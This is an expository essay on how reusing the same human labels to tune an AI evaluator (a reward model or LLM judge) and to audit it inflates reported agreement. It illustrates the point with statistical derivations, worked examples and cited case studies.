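# Reusing the same human labels to train an evaluator and to audit it

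## Evaluators, human labels and what an audit measures

An evaluator is any automatic system that scores or compares an AI system's outputs in place of a person. Developers use evaluators because they need many thousands of these judgments, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. The two main types are the reward model, a model trained on human preferences to give a response a numerical score, and the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare responses.

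Both types depend on human labels. A human label is one person's recorded verdict on one item, and an item is a question together with the response or responses to be judged. Developers use labels to build or adjust an evaluator and to certify it, usually by reporting how often its verdicts match people's. When they use the same or closely related labels for both purposes, an evaluator adjusted to match one set of verdicts is tested on that set, which it tends to match better than it would match a new set from the same people. The reported agreement is then too high, and readers can't tell by how much from the figure alone.

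This matters because developers go on to use the evaluators that have been certified. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained reward models at NVIDIA, picked the best by their scores on two public benchmarks, and used them to train a chat model. Training with one of these reward models raised the chat model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment for agents that operate computer programs, a single judge produces the headline score and also filters the training data. Models trained with such an evaluator pick up its systematic errors. Developers can also use evaluators as gates before a release. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a gate as a series of noisy tests, each with a miss rate, the probability that an unacceptable model passes. A team that trusts an inflated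 agreement figure will underestimate the miss rate.

### From a preference to a training label

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Three to five annotators score each comparison from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. The procedure keeps the three scores that lie closest together and rounds their average. In an invented example, the prompt asks why the sky turns red at sunset. Response 1 explains it correctly in two sentences, while Response 2 runs to three paragraphs and gets one fact wrong. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1, and their average rounds to −2. Response 1 becomes the "chosen" response and Response 2 the "rejected" one. If the three scores had instead been −1, −1 and 1, their average would have rounded to 0, a tie, and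 the item would not have been used to train the reward model.

Five human labels have now become one training label, which doesn't record that two annotators preferred Response 2. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice also discards the strength of the preference and keeps only its direction.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a response into one number, r. The standard way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which response a person will choose:

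P(Response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response the human chose. Suppose the human chose Response 1, and the model starts out scoring Response 1 at 0.4 and Response 2 at 1.2. The model then gives the human's choice a probability of 0.31, for a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.69 and the loss 0.37. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. The finished model's verdict on an item is whichever response scores higher, and an auditor can compare that verdict with a human label.

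An LLM judge can handle the same item without any labels. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat assistants. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore the order and length of the responses, and end with a code for the better assistant or a tie. The developer pastes in the question and the two responses. Developers usually bring in labels later, when they find that the judge's verdicts differ from people's and start to make adjustments.

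### How labels shape an evaluator

Human labels most obviously shape an evaluator through its weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Reward models get their weights from labels as just described, and developers fine-tune some LLM judges on labels too. A calibration map leaves the judge unchanged and translates its scores. If a judge gives 4 out of 5 to responses that people rate at 3, the map turns a 4 into a 3. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) fits such a map on a small labelled set by matching percentiles, so that a score at the judge's 70th percentile becomes the human score at the 70th percentile. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses a related method, which fits a string of numerical vectors placed before the judge's text input.

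Most practitioners would recognise all of this as fitting and expect to need separate labels for a test. Labels can also shape an evaluator through few-shot examples, prompt edits, a decision threshold or the choice among candidate judges. It is easy to forget that these are training too, since none of them changes a weight.

Few-shot examples are solved cases placed in the prompt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) split 30 human-labelled samples, giving 20 to a program that builds examples into the judge's prompt and keeping 10 for evaluation. On those 10, the judge's average closeness to the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The effect varies a good deal between judges. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) put five annotated examples per criterion into the prompts of four small models, and agreement rose by 11.8 percentage points for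 one model and fell by 0.2 for another. These figures are rough because there were only 44 usable cases, but the examples clearly changed the verdicts. In the model with no net gain, agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another.

Editing an evaluator's prompt or scoring rubric, and keeping the edits that raise agreement with human labels, can fit the evaluator to those labels as training its weights does, though more gradually. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) wanted a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text written by a language model conveyed the facts the model had been given. They labelled 540 texts by hand, then repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring the ratings of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their own.

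A threshold turns a score into a decision. In *PragReST* (2026), a judge is asked whether an answer is correct, and the pipeline accepts the answer if the probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by more than 0.8. A lower threshold would accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) selects the thresholds for its main results on the evaluation set itself, and repeats the selection in an appendix on 100 separate solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best threshold and reporting its performance on the same small set gives optimistic estimates.

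Kochelka and colleagues ran their final prompt on five judge configurations and adopted Kimi K3, which offered the best balance of agreement and cost. Kimi K3 had not been trained on their labels, but the labels helped determine which configuration became the evaluator.

An evaluator's tuning set consists of all the labels that influenced it, directly or indirectly. An audit set consists of labels used only to measure the finished evaluator.

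### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and an evaluator each mark 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable, with these invented results:

| | Evaluator: acceptable | Evaluator: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: acceptable | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person: unacceptable | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match: 76 + 12 = 88 out of 100, or 88%. Some of those matches would occur by luck, because both mark most responses acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, set it out,

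kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement, calculated from the totals, is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An evaluator that accepted every response would agree with this person 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

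Sensitivity and specificity split the errors by type. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity as the probability that the judge accepts a response that people consider correct, and specificity as the probability that it rejects one that people consider incorrect. In the table, sensitivity is 76/80, or 95%, and specificity is 12/20, or 60%. For a release gate the 60% is the worrying number, since the evaluator accepts 8 of the 20 bad responses, and an agreement of 88% gives little hint of it. (When the task is to compare two responses in arbitrary order, neither verdict is the "positive" one, and auditors normally report percent agreement or kappa.)

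Percent agreement and kappa also depend on the mix of items. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but 95 of every 100 responses are acceptable, agreement rises to about 93% while kappa falls to about 0.44. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, because its validation sets are deliberately imbalanced. Omitting kappa also has a drawback, since percent agreement can be high when kappa is much lower. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench and found that 85% agreement went with a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably does not account for the whole gap, because their percentage leaves out items that people called ties. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

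How the auditor draws the sample affects the result. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) checked a judge that decides whether a predicted editing request matches the one a user really made. The study sampled 50 cases that the judge had counted as matches and 50 that it had not, and hid the verdicts from the human annotator. The annotator and the judge agreed on 93 of the 100 cases. Because the judge's verdicts were evenly split, chance agreement was 50%, which gives the reported kappa of 0.86. The 93% applies to that even split and would change if true matches were rare in practice. *CUA-Universe* also sampled accepted and rejected cases equally, but reweighted the results to the real proportions and reported 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94.

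An evaluator's agreement with people is easier to interpret when we know how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

### What an audit should estimate

An audit should estimate the agreement of this finished evaluator with new human labels on new items from the intended population. In symbols, the target is

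A(f) = P(f(X) = Y),

where f is the evaluator with its weights, prompt, examples, threshold and any calibration map all fixed, X is an item drawn from the population on which people will use it, and Y is a label from the kind of person whose judgement it is meant to stand in for. Kappa, sensitivity and specificity have counterparts defined over the same population. Agreement on the tuning set is a different quantity, because f already depends on those items and labels; statisticians call the expected gap between the two optimism.

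Kochelka and colleagues measured DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels on both the 540 labels used for tuning and 108 labels kept out of the prompt revisions. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.555 on the first set and 0.350 on the second. Some of the drop may be noise, because 108 is a small sample. But kappa changed by no more than 0.05 for the other four configurations, which used the same prompt on the same texts, so a harder second sample probably doesn't explain the drop. The team also looked at the 108 labels before choosing Kimi K3, whose kappa stayed at 0.71, so strictly speaking those labels also influenced the final evaluator.

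The population in the definition covers annotators as well as items. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of ratings for the same 1,600 news summaries. The average correlation was 0.55 with a panel of three experts and 0.04 with a panel of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the panel, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The panels also followed different procedures, with the experts seeing their colleagues' first scores before a second round, and the study could not identify why the panels' ratings differed. Still, a report that this judge "agrees with humans" would mean little without specifying which humans.

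Human labels can be wrong even when the audit is clean. Annotators work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. An evaluator that learned the same habit would still score well in a clean audit. Consistency among annotators does not show that their labels are right either. Both of Narayanan's panels gave reliable average ratings, yet they measured different things.

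An audit also does not show how good the judged AI system is. Lee and colleagues give the formula that connects the audit's results to the system's quality. The evaluator in the table has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. If people would accept half of a system's responses, this evaluator accepts 0.95 × 50% + 0.40 × 50%, or 67.5%, of the system's responses. If people would accept 95%, it accepts about 92%. The same evaluator's raw acceptance rate therefore overstates the weaker system's quality and slightly understates the stronger one's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several corrections for recovering the rate at which people themselves would accept or prefer a system's responses. One of them is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which adjusts the average of many judge scores by the judge's average error on a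 few human-labelled items.

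## Why agreement on the training labels is too high

Optimism arises because each tuning label has influenced the evaluator's verdict on its own item. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, derived the size of this effect for rules that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The paper's central formula assumes nothing about how the rule works inside, so it also covers reward models and LLM judges.

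### Deriving optimism

Each of the n items is a pair of responses. The human label Yᵢ on item i is +1 if the annotator prefers Response 1 and −1 if the annotator prefers Response 2. The evaluator's verdict Vᵢ uses the same coding. The product VᵢYᵢ is +1 when the label and verdict match and −1 when they differ, so agreement on the item is (1 + VᵢYᵢ)/2, which equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Now let another annotator from the same pool label the same item. The new label has the same distribution as the old one, but it played no part in building the evaluator, so it is independent of the verdict. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, which gives

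expected agreement with the tuning label = (1 + E[VᵢYᵢ]) / 2,

expected agreement with a fresh label = (1 + E[Vᵢ]E[Yᵢ]) / 2.

The difference between E[VᵢYᵢ] and E[Vᵢ]E[Yᵢ] is the covariance of verdict and label. Averaged over items,

optimism = (1/n) Σ ½ Cov(Vᵢ, Yᵢ).

The expectations run over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, in which new annotators label the same items and the developer builds the evaluator again. The covariance is positive if the verdict on an item tends to be +1 in the repetitions where its label happened to be +1. It makes no difference whether the label acts through the weights, an example in the prompt or a threshold. (Efron codes labels as 0 and 1, which turns the ½ into a 2.)

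Efron also rewrites the covariance in a form that is easier to interpret. Let q be the probability that an annotator chooses +1 on an item. Let a be the probability that the evaluator answers +1 when the tuning label is +1, and b the same probability when the tuning label is −1. The optimism on that item is then

2q(1 − q) × (a − b).

The optimism in agreement on the training labels depends on how likely two annotators are to disagree about an item and how much the item's label affects the evaluator's verdict. If annotators never disagree, or if the label has no effect on the verdict, there is no optimism.

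Since a − b cannot exceed 1, optimism on the same items cannot exceed the rate at which two annotators disagree. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of annotators disagreed 11.1% of the time. If an evaluator were fitted to one label per item on similar items, its agreement with those labels could exceed its agreement with new labels by at most about 11 percentage points. The limit is higher for tasks on which annotators disagree more often.

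### The memorising evaluator

A lookup table stores every label in the tuning set and repeats it when the same item comes up again, so it scores 100% in sample whatever the labels are.

Suppose the two responses are equally good on every item and annotators in effect flip a fair coin. The table's verdict equals the training label, so their covariance is the label's variance, which is 1. Optimism is half of that, or 50 percentage points, and the table agrees with fresh labels 50% of the time.

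Suppose instead that annotators choose +1 with probability 0.8 on every item. The average label is 0.6, its variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and optimism is 32 points. The table matches 100% of the training labels and 68% of fresh labels. Its kappa drops from 1 to 0, because two people who each answered +1 at random 80% of the time would also agree on 68% of items.

An evaluator that always answered +1 would agree with about 80% of the tuning labels and 80% of the fresh ones. A developer who compared it with the lookup table on the tuning labels would choose the lookup table, which scores 20 points higher on those labels but 12 points lower on fresh ones.

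On one item in five, the recorded label goes against the usual preference, perhaps because of who happened to label it or how carefully they read. The table reproduces all of this noise, but a new annotator has no reason to depart from the usual preference on the same items.

Training a reward model creates some pressure to reproduce errors in the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) splits the usual training loss into a part measured against people's true preferences and a part measured against erroneous labels. Training minimises both, and the second part dominates on items where errors are likely. But a reward model can also learn the true preferences from noisy labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on partly or wholly random labels. With half the labels random, the model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench,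 a public test of reward models, compared with 0.843 with the original labels. With all the labels random, it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Those benchmark scores involve new items as well as new labels, and the new items are a separate source of loss. The lookup table's fall from 100% to 68% happens on items it has already seen. It has no stored label for an unseen item, and if it picks one by coin toss, its agreement drops to 50%. The derivation above accounts for the first 32 points of loss, and the other 18 come from a failure to generalise, which would occur even if annotators never disagreed. An audit on the tuning set detects neither loss.

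### How flexibility changes the gap

The effect of flexibility is easiest to see when an evaluator predicts numerical ratings by ordinary linear regression. Suppose the regression has p parameters and n ratings, and each rating includes random noise with variance σ². A rating's influence on its own fitted value is a number between 0 and 1, and over the whole dataset these influences add up to exactly p. The total covariance between ratings and fitted values is therefore pσ². For squared error the optimism is 2/n times that total:

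optimism = 2pσ²/n.

Optimism is measured here as an increase in error rather than a drop in agreement. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of noise, and shrinks as labels are added.

This formula covers new ratings of the same items. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) extends the analysis to new items. When the inputs are normally distributed, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The table applies both versions to an invented case with 200 ratings and a noise variance of 0.5, assuming the regression has the right form.

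| Parameters | Expected error on tuning ratings | On new ratings of the same items | On new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.668 |
| 150 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.031 |

With two parameters, the three figures barely differ. With 150, the tuning error is the lowest in the table, but the error on new items is by far the highest. With 200, the regression would act as a lookup table, reproducing every rating exactly.

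A linear rule for yes-or-no verdicts can also memorise its training labels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* points out that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points into two groups, even when both groups come from the same distribution. The last layer of a reward model is a linear rule of this kind, applied to an internal representation that is often thousands of numbers long. A developer who froze the rest of the model and fitted only that layer to 1,000 comparisons could usually reproduce all 1,000 labels, even if the labels were random.

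A calibration with two parameters is at the other extreme. Efron's opening example has this structure. A logistic regression with a slope and an intercept predicts whether a football kick will score from its distance, much as a calibration predicts whether a person will accept a response from a judge's score. When fitted to 100 kicks, the rule got 31% of them wrong, and Efron estimated that this understated the true error rate by only 1.2 percentage points. When fitted to 20 of those kicks, it got 40% of them wrong, and he estimated that this was 6.6 points too low. The correction by Lee and colleagues also uses two estimated numbers, sensitivity and specificity, but it doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't inflate the agreement figure.

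Developers can move from one extreme to the other without retraining a model. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) studied ways to combine the verdicts of up to seven judges. These included a weighted sum, with about one parameter per judge, and a table that records the average human label for every pattern of verdicts. If seven judges each accept or reject, there are 128 patterns, and a pattern that occurs only once in the tuning set gets that item's label. On separate test data, simple combinations had a lower error than the full table in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table had a lower error on artificial data where the right answer depended on six judges jointly. Its error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once enough labels covered the patterns.

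A fine-tuned reward model has far more parameters than training labels, but it doesn't simply memorize them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on two collections of human preferences, with 57,900 and 137,000 pairs. Each model had 22.5 million trainable parameters, or hundreds per pair in the smaller collection. For each collection, they trained 25 models and left each pair out of the training data for five of them. They then compared the probability that the models gave to the human's choice with and without that pair in training. For the great majority of pairs, the probability was higher when the pair was in the training data. For most pairs, it was also high when the pair was left out, and large differences were rare.

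Training for three passes through the data, when one pass gave the best validation results, probably widened these gaps. The team also held out whole users rather than single pairs, so the gaps combine optimism with the drop from moving to new prompts and new people. However, the models updated only about 2% of their weights, which probably narrowed the gaps, since earlier research that Verhoeven and colleagues review generally finds that full fine-tuning memorises more.

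In many of the pairs with large gaps in the smaller collection, the person had chosen a very short response. The models tended to favour longer responses on unseen pairs but had memorised the exceptions in their training data. An audit on the training labels would therefore tend to hide this length bias, which is the kind of systematic error an audit should find.

Since parameter counts predict so little here, statisticians use a more general measure. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) defines effective degrees of freedom as the total covariance between labels and fitted values, divided by σ². For ordinary linear regression, this equals the number of parameters. A penalty on large weights lowers it, but effective degrees of freedom can also exceed the number of parameters. In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction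 Error* (2021), a logistic regression with 17 parameters averaged about 23 effective degrees of freedom in simulations.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists know a broader version of this problem as circular analysis or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte and colleagues define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection. They examined all 134 brain-imaging studies using functional MRI that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They couldn't tell in another 20.

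One of their demonstrations began with real scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks. The team used all the data to select voxels, the small volumes that make up a brain image, whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half, and trained a classifier to tell from the activity which task a person was doing. It was right more than 90% of the time, but the same procedure also gave more than 90% on random numbers. When the team chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance for both the real scans and the random numbers. Accuracy at identifying the type of picture fell to about 75% for the real scans, so that part of the result was genuine.

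The leak came from an earlier choice made using all the data, so splitting the data afterwards did not remove it, even though the classifier was never trained on the test half. Developers make the same mistake when they choose a prompt using all their labels before splitting them.

Optimism is the special case of circular analysis in which the data are reused to measure how well a rule predicts. Some authors use the term "circular analysis" more broadly. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, applies it to studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test the new idea against what is already known, and estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies. Fresh labels remove optimism, but fresh data would not fix this broader problem.

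### When reuse does little harm

If a developer has only set a slope and an intercept, as in the two-parameter examples, holding labels back for an audit seems to waste them, because the bias from reusing the training labels is smaller than the sampling error. With 100 labels and 69% agreement, the standard error is about 4.6 points, nearly four times the 1.2-point bias Efron estimated.

I think the objection is right for some fits.

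It holds when there are few parameters, many labels and a stable fitting procedure, so that changing one label barely changes the fitted rule. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, reach similar conditions for PPI. They warn that "double dipping" can let training noise leak into the correction, but they also prove that reuse is safe for one smooth type of regression, provided that no single label has much weight. Their calculation still has to allow for the fit, so it estimates the noise by dividing the sum of squared errors by n minus the effective degrees of freedom, rather than by n. They add that each type of predictor needs its own adjustment.

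Having few parameters is not enough unless the other two conditions also hold. In one of Efron's simulations, a rule with three parameters fitted to 20 labels had an average error rate of 25.4% on those labels and 34.2% on new ones. Stability is a separate requirement because even a rule with one parameter can memorise its labels. For example, the rule "answer +1 if sin(θx) is positive" can match any set of labels on suitably spaced points if θ is large and precise enough.

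An auditor cannot tell from the in-sample figure whether the conditions hold. In the earlier example, where annotators choose +1 with probability 0.8, an evaluator that always answers +1 scores about 80% in sample and 80% on fresh labels. An evaluator that has memorised 60% of a set of coin-flip labels and guesses on the rest also scores about 80% in sample, but 50% on fresh labels.

The covariance depends on how the verdicts would have changed if the labels had been different, which a single fit to one set of labels does not show. Efron estimates it either from a formula for the particular type of model or by simulating new labels and refitting many times. In the 20-label simulation, the formula removed almost all of the average bias. But it relied on a correct model of the noise and a known fitting procedure, and it corrected only the average. Its estimates tended to be largest in the trials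 where the actual gap was smallest.

For an evaluator, the fitting procedure includes everything the developer did with the labels. The final calibration may have two parameters, but the developer may have first tried a dozen prompts and three other calibrations on the same labels. To simulate the optimism, an auditor would have to repeat all of those steps on each new set of labels, including the decisions a person made after reading the errors. Few developers record their work in enough detail for that, and it is usually easier to collect labels that the developer has not used.

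## Tuning prompts and picking judges on the audit labels

If a developer tries several prompts on the same set of labels, keeps the one with the highest agreement and reports that agreement, the figure will usually be too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes this bias as a winner's curse. On a limited sample, some prompts score above their true level by luck, and the prompt with the highest score is probably one of them. The same happens when a developer chooses among rubrics, sets of examples, thresholds or judge models.

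### The best of 50 prompts

Suppose a developer writes 50 prompts for a judge, and each would agree with people on exactly 80% of items in the intended population. The developer tries them all on the same 100 labelled items. A single prompt's score varies around 80% with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 4 points, the top prompt therefore scores about 80 + 2.25 × 4 = 89%, although it would agree with people on only 80% of new items. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.3 points and the top prompt scores about 83%.

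| Prompts tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Inflation with 100 labels | Inflation with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |

Choosing the best of ten prompts on the audit labels inflates the audit score about two thirds as much as choosing the best of fifty, so having tried "only a few" is a weaker excuse than it might seem.

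Relabeling the same 100 items might not expose the problem, because the luck came from which items the developer happened to draw. If annotators always agreed, a second round of labels would give the winner 89% again, and only new items would bring its score back to 80%. The limit derived from Efron's formula, that optimism cannot exceed the rate at which two annotators disagree, applies to new labels on the same items, so it does not cover this case.

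Real prompts also differ in quality, so a search usually finds a better prompt and overstates it at the same time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating the two effects. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

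s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the 50 prompts average 80% agreement, with a standard deviation of 3 points in their true scores and 4 points in the noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the top prompt's measured agreement is about 91%. Only 36% of its 11-point lead over the average is real, so its true agreement is about 84%. With 1,000 labels, the top prompt's measured agreement would be about 87% and its true agreement about 86%. More labels reduce the inflation and lead to a better choice of prompt.

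### Why similar prompts inflate less

When developers compare 50 prompts, most are usually rewrites of one another, and they fail on many of the same items. The difference between two prompts' scores depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

When prompts have equal true agreement, the part of each score's error that they don't share has a standard error of √(d / 2n), where n is the number of labels and d is the share of items on which exactly one of two prompts matches the human label. For two independent prompts at 80%, d is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%, which gives the 4 points used above. If d is only 8% for rewrites of a prompt, the standard error is 2 points, and the best of 50 scores about 84.5% instead of 89%. By the table, choosing the best of five judges with unrelated mistakes would inflate the result by about as much.

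The rest of the error is common to all the prompts. Their scores all rise if the sample is easy and fall if it is hard, which makes the result less precise but doesn't raise it on average.

### Revising a prompt over many rounds

The arithmetic so far assumes a fixed list of candidates. In practice, a developer changes a prompt, keeps the change if agreement rises, and repeats, so each new candidate builds on an earlier lucky choice.

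Hu and Tang measured this effect in automatic loops. In each of 20 rounds, a language model wrote four rewrites of its own instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems, so the scores are accuracies rather than agreement with human judgments. Selection works the same way for either kind of score, because each item counts as a match or a miss.

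With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items exceeded its accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The failures shown to the model for rewriting came from a separate pool, so the selection items affected the result only through decisions to keep or reject each rewrite. In the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other items fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

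Hu and Tang found larger gaps between measured and real gains with GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts by having a language model reflect on failures. With 16 validation items, GEPA's own scores rose 18.8 points on the banking task, but the real gain was 1.2 points. On the question-sorting task, the scores rose 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. When the search started from GEPA's best earlier prompt, the scores rose 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. A prompt that is already good has less room to improve, but luck adds as much to its score as before.

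For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a team and an AI agent used human reviews to guide about 50 revisions to the prompt of a judge that accepts or rejects items. Cohen's kappa against those reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so a developer who kept the best run would be selecting on the judge's randomness as well as on the items. The team tested changes one at a time, ignored small movements in kappa, tried revisions on additional items and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason. These precautions probably kept out some edits that helped only by chance, but the 0.55 still measures agreement with the reviews that guided the revisions, so part of the rise is likely to be optimistic bias.

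### A judge tuned on 540 labels and checked on 108

The results of the other four configurations that Kochelka and colleagues ran with the same prompt help interpret DeepSeek's fall in kappa on held-out labels. The table gives weighted kappa and the percentage of texts where the judge's score exactly matched the human score.

| Judge (reasoning effort) | Kappa, 540 tuning labels | Kappa, 108 held-out labels | Exact match, tuning | Exact match, held-out |
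|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The team used only DeepSeek's errors to revise the prompt, and DeepSeek was the only judge that did clearly worse on new texts. If the revisions had simply fitted the prompt to details of the 540 texts, the other judges should have done worse too. It seems more likely that the team had found wording that compensated for DeepSeek's particular mistakes on those texts.

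DeepSeek's exact-match rate on the 108 held-out texts has a standard error of 4.8 points, so a fall of 6.7 points from the tuning figure would not be surprising by itself. The drop of 0.205 in weighted kappa is stronger evidence, because it is a little more than two standard errors. This estimate treats kappa like a correlation coefficient, which gives rough standard errors of 0.08 on the held-out texts and 0.03 on the tuning texts. The other judges matched the human score 3 to 6 points more often on the held-out texts than on the tuning texts, so harder texts don't explain DeepSeek's decline.

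Randomness between runs is too small to explain the drop. When the team ran the same DeepSeek prompt twice on the 540 texts, kappa was 0.592 in one run and 0.568 in the other.

The team's sampling method is a more serious complication. Most of the generated texts were good, so a random sample would have been mostly 5s. The team therefore scored texts using DeepSeek with an early version of the prompt, and aimed for equal numbers from three groups, those scored 1, those scored 2 to 4, and those scored 5. Choosing items by a judge's own scores tends to collect that judge's mistakes, because a good text that it wrongly marks down lands in one of the rarer groups. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) shows how much this can matter. A judge of database queries had a kappa of 0.04 on 234 items it had flagged itself and 0.42 on 200 random ones.

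Since both of Kochelka's samples followed the same design, this should have lowered both of DeepSeek's figures. The samples may still have differed in their mix of texts. Larger models produced few texts that DeepSeek scored 1, so the tuning sample had 66 texts from that group, 218 from the middle and 256 from the top, instead of 180 of each. The team drew the 108 later, after using up some of the rare low-scoring texts. A different mix would affect DeepSeek's kappa more than the others', because DeepSeek's scores define the groups. Kochelka and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, which is probably the main cause, but 0.205 may reflect a different mix as well as the optimism.

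Choosing Kimi after looking at the held-out labels probably added little bias to its figure, because the winner's curse mainly affects the top-ranked candidate. Kimi ranked third on the tuning labels and fourth on the held-out labels. Claude Opus 5 had the highest kappa on both samples, but the team didn't choose it because of its price.

The choice of judge changed the study's findings on whether models convey facts less faithfully when those facts contradict what they learned in training. The penalty was 0.049 points on the five-point scale with Kimi as the judge and 0.177 with DeepSeek. A team that had tuned only DeepSeek would have reported a kappa of 0.555 and an effect more than three times as large.

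### Thirty labelled questions for three decisions

A team using expert labels may have too few to set many aside. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, five experts used four criteria to score an AI agent's answers to 30 questions. The paper used the same labels to choose the judge model, supply its few-shot examples and measure the result.

The team compared four models with the experts' majority vote on all 30 questions and picked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall agreement. They set 10 questions aside only after that, for the test in which few-shot examples raised alignment from 0.80 to 0.86.

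The 10 questions supplied no examples, but they had already contributed to Gemini's selection as the judge, so both 0.80 and 0.86 could be slightly high. The difference between them is more trustworthy because the same model produced both figures, but it rests on very little data. Ten questions and four criteria make 40 scores, each worth 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a miss by one step. The total rose from 32 to 34.5, as it would if five scores moved one step closer to the experts' scores and the rest stayed the same.

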